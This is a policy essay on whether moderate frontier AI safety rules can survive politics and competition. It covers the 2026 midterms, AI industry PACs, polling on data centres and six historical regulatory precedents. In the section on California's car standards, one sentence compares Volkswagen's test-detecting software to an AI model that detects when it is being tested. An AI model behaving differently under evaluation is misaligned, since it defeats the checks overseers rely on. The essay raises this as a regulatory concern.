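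A network's overall record is a poor measure of its influence, because the network can choose races that its candidates would win anyway. White (2026) shows this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks modelled themselves on. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

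The Bores primary is also hard to interpret. Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one and still lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future may have mainly wanted to frighten other legislators. If so, it had limited success, since 26 House members joined an AI safety caucus five months later.

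The industry's money probably did not cause Graham's defeat either. Republicans also lost the Senate race in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and Graham might have lost even without their help. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, did call her "Data Center Darline", which suggests that support from AI companies was a burden.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican whose AI safety bill in Utah was opposed by the White House, won his state senate race by 69.5% to 30.5%. Defying the administration evidently did not end his career, but the margin doesn't show that it won him votes, because Utah is strongly Republican. Comparing his share of the vote with that of other Republicans on the same ballots would be a better test, though even if he outperformed them, the reason might be a weak opponent. Manny Rutinel won in Colorado after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign, but he also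 benefited from a very good year for Democrats.

The industry may spend its money differently in the next election. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September. Altman said the following month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and intends to spend in the 2028 campaign. Legislators who support audits can therefore expect well-funded opponents in some primaries, but the 2026 results give them less reason to fear those opponents.

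### What voters want and how much they care

Polls about AI measure different things. Some ask whether people support regulation, and others ask how much the subject matters to them.

| Poll | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Likely voters nationwide | Whether state and federal regulators should have a hand in AI policy | More than 70% in favour |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | US adults | Whether to keep AI safety and data security rules even if development slows | 80% would keep them, 9% preferred speed |
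| Navigator Research, December 2025 | Not specified | Whether they favour more AI regulation | Support ahead by 48 points |
| August 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Whether they support data centres in their community | 65% opposed |
| NBC News, October 2026 | Voters | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centres |
| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | How much data centres affected their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% a "major" factor |

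In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) cite the May and December 2025 polls as evidence that voters overwhelmingly want regulation. Voters probably do, but the poll questions were easy to agree with. A person can want regulators to "have a hand" in AI policy without having a view on compulsory audits or a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

The Gallup question is more useful because people had to choose between safety and speed. But it did not mention China, and some people who would accept slower progress might object if they thought a rival would take the lead. The elections provide a little evidence on this. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology and telecoms companies, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Her judgement is more credible because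 it contradicts her own party's message, but it is still one lobbyist's impression of a campaign.

In NBC's October poll, 3% of voters chose data centres as the country's most important issue. A month later, 56% said in the NBC exit poll that data centres had been a crucial or major factor. The results differ mostly because voters could name only one most important issue but could call any number of issues major factors. Both results are consistent with an electorate that cares about data centres but cares more about prices.

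News organisations also describe the exit poll question differently. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) mentions only data centres, while Lau and colleagues write of "AI and data centers". With either wording, someone angry about an electricity bill could have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control over advanced AI. The poll is therefore weak evidence that voters want moderate safety rules.

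### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. These state gains may matter as much as the result in Congress, because some of the new majorities could copy the frontier safety laws of California, New York or Illinois.

AI was one of many reasons for the Democratic victory. According to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said his party had won on affordability, and voters were angry about the economy and a war with Iran that had raised petrol prices.

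Data centres nonetheless seem to have helped some Democrats. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that candidates with hard-line positions on data centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia that Republicans had long held. The August survey found that opponents of local data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the survey's researchers, suggests that Republicans suffered from their ties to an unpopular industry. But a survey taken before the election can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

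There is also some evidence against a large effect. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, reducing Democrats' advantage on the issue. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to run such advertisements.

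### What data-centre moratoria do to the middle

On election day, voters supported limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, or 39 by Reason's count. A moratorium on construction is much stricter than a safety plan, but it addresses different problems, such as electricity bills, which an independent audit of a model would not reduce. In the August survey, 28% of respondents raised environmental concerns, 15% mentioned their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry.

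A moratorium on new data centres lets politicians oppose AI companies without supporting moderate safety rules. In New York, for example, Hochul weakened the RAISE Act before she halted new data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised a moratorium in her state. Both can tell voters that they have stood up to the industry, whether or not they make AI companies report incidents.

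Moratoria also make it easier for opponents to connect AI regulation with losing to China. In response to Hochul's order, a White House official said Democrats wanted to weaken America's competitive edge. That claim is more plausible for a halt to construction than for a duty to report accidents, since developers need data centres to train and run their models. Republicans who support audits may have trouble convincing their voters that they don't also want to halt construction.

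A threatened moratorium could instead make a company more willing to accept moderate rules, if accepting them would let it build. But different people control AI rules and construction. Congress could require audits in exchange for overriding state laws on AI models, but that would not bind a county board that decides where companies may build. To include construction in the bargain, Congress would also have to override local decisions on land and electricity, which would anger many of the voters who have just rejected data centres. Developers therefore have little reason to expect that supporting an audit law will protect their construction plans.

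Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, is more optimistic. He expects the popularity of AI safety to force candidates of both parties to criticise technology companies in 2028. But his group campaigns for safety rules, and he concluded from Graham's defeat that "being pro-data center can't help you", advice a candidate could follow without mentioning catastrophic risk.

### Who would fight to keep a rule

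Committed defenders of moderate rules include safety organisations, the legislators who wrote the state laws, a few dozen members of Congress and some people inside the AI companies. Public First has shown that this side can also raise large sums, but much of its support comes from Anthropic, and it could lose money if that company's interests changed.

The wider public is a less dependable ally because it is unlikely to notice if somebody weakens a rule. People who live near a planned data centre can see the building site and their electricity bills, but almost nobody would know that a company had stopped reporting certain incidents or had chosen a more lenient auditor. Patashnik expects organised groups to undo a reform under these conditions, after public attention has faded.

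Broad approval still helps in an open vote because it makes outright repeal embarrassing, as the Senate's rejection of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws suggests. It protects a moderate rule much less when an official raises a threshold or the Commerce Department declines to license any auditors. The rule would then depend on a few specialists to notice the change, and on enough Republicans to object while their own president is in office.

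## What earlier technology rules show about lasting under competition

The oldest US frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, so nobody knows how such laws fare after a decade of competition. Some older technology rules have a long record. Six examples are US drug approval, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, California's car emission standards, bank capital requirements, US limits on encryption, and the safety guidelines for genetic engineering. Four differences help explain why some held better than others: who bore the cost, whether anyone could check compliance, whether companies or countries not bound by the rule gained by staying out, and who defended the rule later.

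Several of these rules were much stricter than the centrist AI package. Drug approval rules, for instance, require a license for every new medicine.

### Drug approval after two disasters

Under the first federal drug law, of 1906, a manufacturer could sell a medicine without telling the government anything about it. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a court case against the seller of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that he promoted for diabetes. Officials produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but they had to prove that he intended to defraud his customers, and the jury sided with him.

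A senator introduced a stricter bill in 1933. It stalled in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, an official history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1937, a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and 107 people died, many of them children. Congress passed the law the following year. It required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but an application succeeded automatically if the FDA did not act in time.

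The 1962 law has a similar history. Senator Estes Kefauver mainly wanted to lower drug prices, and his bill lacked support until the public learned about thalidomide, a sleeping pill linked to thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. Congress then required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it. *Orphans in the Market* notes that legislators had by then removed most of the measures on price competition. The scandal helped only the bill's safety and effectiveness provisions.

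Manufacturers paid for the trials, and patients waited longer for new drugs. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the 1962 law had greatly slowed the arrival of new medicines without measurably improving safety. A year later, another researcher, Wardell, documented a "drug lag" between the United States and other developed countries. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, which recounts both findings, argues against such delays. But Congress kept the requirement and reduced the delay in other ways. In 1992, the FDA formalised a faster route for drugs for serious illnesses, and new fees from companies paid for 60% more staff to review applications.

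A company gains little by staying outside this system, because it must satisfy the FDA before it can sell to Americans, wherever it is based. Companies with approved drugs also have approvals to protect. When a Texas judge moved to suspend the approval of the abortion drug mifepristone in April 2023, Pfizer's chief executive and dozens of other industry leaders signed a letter supporting the FDA's authority, CNN (2023) reported. According to Citeline's *Biopharma Companies*, 169 companies, executives, directors and investors also filed a brief against the ruling, though the trade group PhRMA did not join. This support for the FDA's power to make lasting decisions is not quite the same as support for strict ones.

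Foreign competition has had more effect on the rules for early trials, since companies can run those elsewhere. In August 2026, the FDA warned in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that Phase 1 trials, the first tests in people, can take two years in the United States but nine months in China. Companies can generally use data from Chinese and Australian trials when they apply to the FDA, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*. The US health department had already announced a plan to make early trials easier to start (Gardner, 2026, *HHS, responding to China’s rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*). The FDA is now clarifying what data it needs and planning a pilot scheme in which outside experts help companies prepare their applications. In November, the biotechnology lobby published seven proposals for countering China (Wu, 2026, *BIO unveils plan for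 US to remain biotech’s ‘global leader’*).

Competition loosened the rules that companies could escape by moving, but the requirement to get approval before sale stayed in place. Frontier AI laws are more like the approval requirement, since a developer can't escape them by moving its laboratory.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer members to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Later amendments tightened this to an almost complete ban in those countries by 1996, and every country in the United Nations has now joined the protocol.

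The Montreal Protocol's drafters anticipated that some countries might stay out and sell CFCs to everyone else. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* gave members one year after the treaty took effect to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-members. From 1993, developing-country members could not export the gases to non-members. Members were also to list products containing the gases, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-members. UNEP's amended text extends the import bans to more substances.

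The original two-developer game shows why this mattered. A country that used the gases while others gave them up would get 4 instead of 3. Suppose losing all its export markets would lower its payoff by 1.5. If members made up half of the world market, the ban would lower an outsider's payoff by 0.75, which is less than the 1 it gained by staying out. Once members made up more than two thirds, the loss would exceed 1, and the outsider would do better to join. Each country that joined therefore gave the rest a stronger reason to join.

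Compliance was also cheaper than it first seemed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had been developing substitutes and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A ban that applied to everyone would create a market for the substitutes, which gave their producers a reason to want it enforced. Richer member countries also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch.

Scientists can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air, but they can't tell that way whether an AI developer has skipped a test. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply soon afterwards.

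The trade ban is easier to copy. Large markets could refuse models from developers without a safety framework, so foreign developers would lose customers by staying outside the rule. But customs officers can't stop someone from downloading a published model the way they could stop a shipment of refrigerators.

### California's car standards

The federal Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but makes an exception for California, which can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. Other states may then copy California's standards. Carmakers bear the cost of the standards and pass some of it on to buyers. They can't avoid it by moving their factories, because the standards apply to the cars they sell.

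Regulators can measure car exhaust, but Volkswagen still evaded their tests. It sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions only during the test. The cars went on sale in the United States for the 2009 model year, and the company admitted the deception in 2015, after independent researchers measured emissions on the road. Checks on AI models face a similar difficulty if a model can detect when it is being tested.

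California's exception gave the state decades of influence, but the exception depends on the federal government. In February 2025, the EPA reclassified three of the state's waivers as "rules". One covered California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and the other two covered trucks (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"* (2025)). Reclassification brought them under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority (Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025)). Congress voted to cancel all three in May, even though the Senate's parliamentarian had advised that the law did not apply to waivers (Environmental Defense Fund's *President Signs Congressional Review Act Resolutions Attacking State Clean Vehicle Standards*). Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June.

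A year later, the EPA did the same with four more waivers, the oldest from 2009, and in July 2026 with another two (court opinion in *California v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*). Carmakers had been complying with one of the threatened standards since 2009, according to the Sierra Club's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump EPA's Efforts to Attack Clean Air Waivers* (2026). In September, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the EPA to restore the previous position until she decided the case, and called the agency's approach "gamesmanship" (Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*).

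California and its allied states have defended the standards throughout, but the industry's support has been unreliable. In 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW made their own emissions agreement with California, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler supported the federal government against the state. In 2023, the main truck makers promised to meet California's standards whatever the outcome of legal challenges to them. Two years later, after Congress cancelled the waivers and so removed the legal threat behind that promise, four of those companies abandoned it and sued the state in *Daimler Truck North America LLC*.

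Unlike these standards, state AI laws need no federal waiver. Congress can override them only by passing an ordinary law, which would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. State AI laws would lose this advantage if a federal AI law let states keep stricter rules only with a federal department's permission.

### Bank capital requirements

A bank's capital is shareholders' money that can absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks prefer to hold less of it because borrowing is usually cheaper. In the 1980s, American banks complained that stricter requirements at home would make them lose business to Japanese banks that held less. The United States and Britain first agreed on common requirements, which pressured Japan and other countries to join a wider agreement.

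Competition helped to produce a common rule in the Basel Accord of 1988, in which regulators from a dozen rich countries agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary $100 business loan had a weight of 100% and required $8 of capital, while a $100 mortgage had a weight of 50% and required $4. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the standard.

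The 8% capital requirement stayed in place, but the protection it was supposed to provide weakened considerably. Banks moved loans into separate companies that the rule barely covered, and bought assets whose official risk weights were too low. A 2004 revision then let large banks estimate some risks with their own models. A bank whose model halved the weight of a $100 business loan would need only $4 of capital for it instead of $8, with the 8% requirement unchanged. A safety framework has the same weakness when the developer sets its own limits. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on higher requirements.

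In 2018, ten years after the financial crisis, Congress raised the main threshold for stricter supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. In its official review, the Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed the bank's directors and managers, and then its own supervisors, who did not appreciate the bank's weaknesses or make it fix the ones they found. It also partly blamed the 2018 law and its own changes to supervision in response (RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023)). The law firm Davis Polk disputes this last part. It calls the review a rushed self-assessment and prefers a later report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, which it considers more independent.

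The failures did not make American rules stricter for long. A July 2023 proposal would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 19%, and the industry fought it. In March 2026, regulators instead proposed cuts of 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*, 2026). cash.ch's *Grossbanken müssen laut Fed künftig weniger Kapital vorhalten* called this a victory for Wall Street after years of lobbying. In September, the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 to change its yearly tests of how banks would cope with a crisis. It will ask for comments on the scenarios and average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026).

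Regulators did keep one lesson from 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had been allowed to leave the falling value of many of its bonds out of its capital figures. According to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, the March proposal would phase in, over five years, a requirement that banks of that size count such losses. The same package aims to stop lending from moving to companies outside the regulated banking sector, which gain when banks' requirements rise. The Basel Accord therefore reduced competition between countries but left banks competing with domestic lenders it did not cover.

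### The Clipper chip and encryption exports

In the early 1990s, American companies needed an arms export licence to sell strong encryption abroad. The government generally approved only products with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. The rule also affected Americans, because it discouraged companies from building strong encryption into products they hoped to sell everywhere.

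In April 1993, the Clinton administration offered a centrist compromise between banning strong encryption and allowing its unrestricted sale. Companies could freely export products containing the Clipper chip, which provided strong encryption but gave the government a copy of each chip's key. Police with legal authorisation could use the key to listen to a suspect's calls. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes free export as the carrot and the licensing rules as the stick.

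Hardly anyone outside the government wanted the Clipper chip. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, telling the Senate in 1996 that a future government could use such a system to watch its opponents. The digital rights group EFF, which campaigned against the chip, says that the security researcher Matt Blaze and others showed that its design was flawed. Anyone could also get strong encryption without the chip, and Crypto Museum credits free programs such as PGP and Nautilus with hastening Clipper's end.

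According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005), Clipper was no longer a serious proposal by mid-1994. In August 1995, researchers in Europe broke the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's web browser by running clusters of workstations for eight days. The same method would not have worked against a 128-bit key, which has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values. Foreign customers had no reason to buy weak American encryption when they could get strong encryption elsewhere.

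Industry and privacy groups lobbied Congress, where five committees took up a bill to loosen the export rules. In September 1999, the administration announced that it would allow keys of any length, with some exceptions, and issued the new rules in January 2000 (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Technology*). *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) says the industry saw this as a victory.

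Export controls on encryption are the clearest case of competition defeating a rule. American exporters lost sales to foreign sellers, nobody could stop free software at a border, and only police and intelligence agencies wanted to keep the controls. Clipper was a compromise, but it still failed because it required companies and users to accept a condition they disliked in exchange for encryption they could soon get without it.

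### Recombinant DNA

In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating a dangerous microbe. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines, which required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The guidelines were mandatory for researchers with federal money but voluntary for companies.

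Researchers had to spend time and buy equipment to comply. Their institutions set up committees to check compliance, and a laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grant. Outsiders did gain a small advantage. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a British military laboratory to meet the strictest precautions. The new company Genentech built its version of the gene chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and produced human insulin first.

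The NIH loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines in December 1978 and several more times over the next few years. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, NIH director Fredrickson calls the first revision the end of a long struggle. By early 1979, even Maxine Singer, one of the first biologists to call for caution, worried that the NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly.

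In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted some recombinant DNA research for several months, then allowed it under an ordinance based on the NIH guidelines. Biotechnology companies later clustered there, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away. The NIH's advisory committee also outlived its original purpose. It admitted more members from outside science in 1978 and later reviewed proposals for human gene therapy.

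### The six cases side by side

| Rule | Who bore the cost | Could anyone check? | Did outsiders gain? | Who defended it later? | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Manufacturers, and patients who waited | Yes, before sale | Not in the US market, but early trials moved abroad | The FDA and many drug companies | Approval still compulsory, early trials eased |
| Montreal Protocol | Makers and users of CFCs | Yes, partly by sampling the air | Little, because of the trade bans | Governments and makers of substitutes | Stricter and universal |
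| California car standards | Carmakers and buyers | Yes, though one maker cheated for years | Not in states that used the standards | California, allied states, some carmakers | Congress cancelled three waivers, others in court |
| Bank capital | Banks and their customers | Partly, since banks estimated some risks themselves | Yes, lenders outside the rules | Regulators, until their leaders changed | Stricter than in 1988, with cuts proposed |
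| Encryption limits | US exporters and users | Not for free software | Yes, foreign sellers | Police and intelligence agencies | Mostly gone by 2000 |
| DNA guidelines | Researchers | Mostly, through grants and local committees | A little | The NIH and many scientists | Much looser, but still in use |

Competition from outsiders explains the two extreme cases well, but not California's losses. The encryption rules collapsed when buyers could go elsewhere, and the Montreal Protocol grew stronger when its members made sure that outsiders could not profit. In California's case, no foreign rival undercut the state's standards, and carmakers could not escape them. Political opponents gained control of the federal government and found a way to cancel waivers with a simple majority. A rule can therefore fall without competitive pressure, and protecting it against competitors does not protect it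 against a hostile Congress.

Defenders of a rule mattered most when they had invested in it. The makers of CFC substitutes would have lost money if the ban had ended, and drug companies would lose money if a court could easily cancel an approval. Truck makers that had only signed a promise changed sides. AI auditors and compliance staff may one day have a similar stake in AI rules, but there are still few of them.

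### Loosening after evidence, loosening after pressure

A rule may have failed if the people who made it relaxed it because its opponents became more powerful, but not if they relaxed it because the danger turned out to be small. It is hard to tell which happened, because opponents usually claim that the evidence has changed in either case.

The DNA guidelines are the best example of rules loosened in response to evidence. Specialists on the common laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* concluded in 1977 that researchers were very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic disease. In a direct test run by the NIH, scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found the combination far less infectious than the virus itself. But there was also pressure to loosen the rules, because the scientists who judged the evidence wanted to do the experiments, and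 the NIH was both their regulator and their main source of money. Some of the test results also came out after the first revision.

Direct tests were valuable because years without an accident are hard to interpret. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 90% chance of an accident-free year, or dangerous, with a 60% chance. Without a safety rule, five accident-free years would favour the safe explanation by 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1, making it about 88% likely. But if a rule raises the dangerous technology's chance of an accident-free year to 90% as well, five such years are no evidence of which kind it is, and the technology is still 50% likely to be dangerous. A legislature that repealed the rule because nothing had gone wrong would be making a mistake. The decade of calm before Congress loosened bank supervision in 2018 was similarly ambiguous evidence.

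| Loosening | What happened before it | Mainly evidence or pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA guidelines, from 1978 | Expert reviews and direct tests | Evidence, though researchers also lobbied |
| Encryption exports, 1999–2000 | Weak keys broken, strong products sold abroad, lobbying | Both |
| US bank supervision, 2018 | Ten years without a major crisis, lobbying | Pressure |
| California waivers, 2025 | A change of government | Pressure |
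| Bank capital proposals, 2026 | Years of lobbying, new leaders at the regulators | Mostly pressure, though regulators disagree |
| Early drug trials, 2026 | Trials moving to China | Pressure from foreign competition |
| One main drug trial instead of two, 2026 | A decision by the FDA's leaders | Disputed |

The FBI was right that criminals would use strong encryption, but researchers and foreign sellers showed that export rules could not keep it from criminals. That evidence counted against the rules without making the danger smaller. Similarly, evidence that an AI safeguard is useless would be a good reason to replace it, but not to conclude that the models are harmless.

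The stated reasons for the California decision had nothing to do with pollution. According to the complaint that the California Attorney General (2026) filed that June, the EPA justified sending more waivers to Congress on the legal ground that each one "is now a rule". The bank proposals are a harder case because officials on both sides claimed to be following the experience of the previous fifteen years. Michelle Bowman, who led the work at the Federal Reserve, said that the original reforms had been necessary but that excessive requirements on low-risk lending had done unintended harm. Her colleague Michael Barr, who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, cast the only vote against the proposals.

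The FDA's new policy on evidence is also disputed. In February 2026, the agency's leaders announced that drug approval would normally require one main trial instead of two. Former FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the change, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). At the usual threshold, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck and a 0.06% chance of passing two independent ones. The gap should be smaller in practice, because the draft guidance also asks for confirmatory evidence (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). The law's words, "substantial evidence", have not changed since 1962. The FDA's 2019 guidance had called two trials more convincing than one, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA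 Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*.

Writing down the reason for a rule in advance makes later excuses for weakening it easier to spot. If an AI law required six weeks of testing because models sometimes behave dangerously only after long use, a company that wanted two weeks would have to show that shorter tests now find the same problems. Pointing out that a foreign rival tests for two weeks would not meet that standard.

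### How well the comparison fits AI

None of these technologies is quite like AI. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with another gas, and few people noticed, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy and no substitute. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology, but adds that such differences don't necessarily make comparisons less useful.

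Encryption may be the closest match to AI, which would be discouraging. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that both are algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It suggests that governments might therefore control AI in similar ways by default. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, is wary of that model and instead matches rules to types of AI. A dangerous system that needs large resources and physical assets might suit controls like those on nuclear technology, while one that is dangerous but easy to obtain might suit controls like those on genetic engineering.

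Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, but once someone publishes its weights, the model is as hard to recall as a free encryption program. The encryption case is therefore a strong warning about rules to control published models, and a weaker one about duties on the few companies that can train the leading ones. Those duties are also much less demanding than Clipper was, and a developer does not lose foreign customers by reporting an incident to California.

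The speed of AI development makes these precedents less reassuring. Katja Grace, who studied Asilomar as a precedent for AI, notes that recombinant DNA was also only a few years old and progressing quickly when the scientists met. But their guidelines were in place for two and a half years before the first major revision, long enough for experiments to inform it. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. Fixed numerical limits also become outdated. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years, and a 40-bit encryption key becomes about as easy to break as a 33-bit key was before. The 1962 drug law has lasted better because its test is whether a medicine works, regardless of how chemists made it.

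Military value is the biggest difference between these earlier cases and AI. Military leaders were not asking for more CFCs, and the American encryption controls existed partly because intelligence agencies wanted them. Defence officials have reasons both to restrict AI and to speed it up. In the DNA case, the scientists at Asilomar could not have known that the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme, whose researchers went on to use the new genetic methods. That programme put no pressure on the American guidelines, because the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and officials did not know the programme's scale. If Washington discovered a secret Chinese AI project of that size, it would be much less likely to leave the rules for its own developers unchanged.

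These six cases are also a biased sample. People remember rules that lasted for decades or failed dramatically, and forget those that lawmakers quietly dropped after two years. Suppose 20 of every 100 moderate technology rules last, and historians write about half of the lasting ones but only a tenth of the others. Readers would then know of 10 that lasted and 8 that did not, and would think 56% of such rules last rather than 20%.

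Looking only at laws that followed disasters misleads in the same way. The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide led to a law, but Congress has still not passed a general data security law, even though hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017. We can't tell from the six cases how likely a moderate AI rule is to last. They are better evidence of how rules weaken. The cases include higher thresholds, firms estimating their own risk, a reclassified waiver and customers who bought elsewhere, and AI rules could weaken in all four ways.
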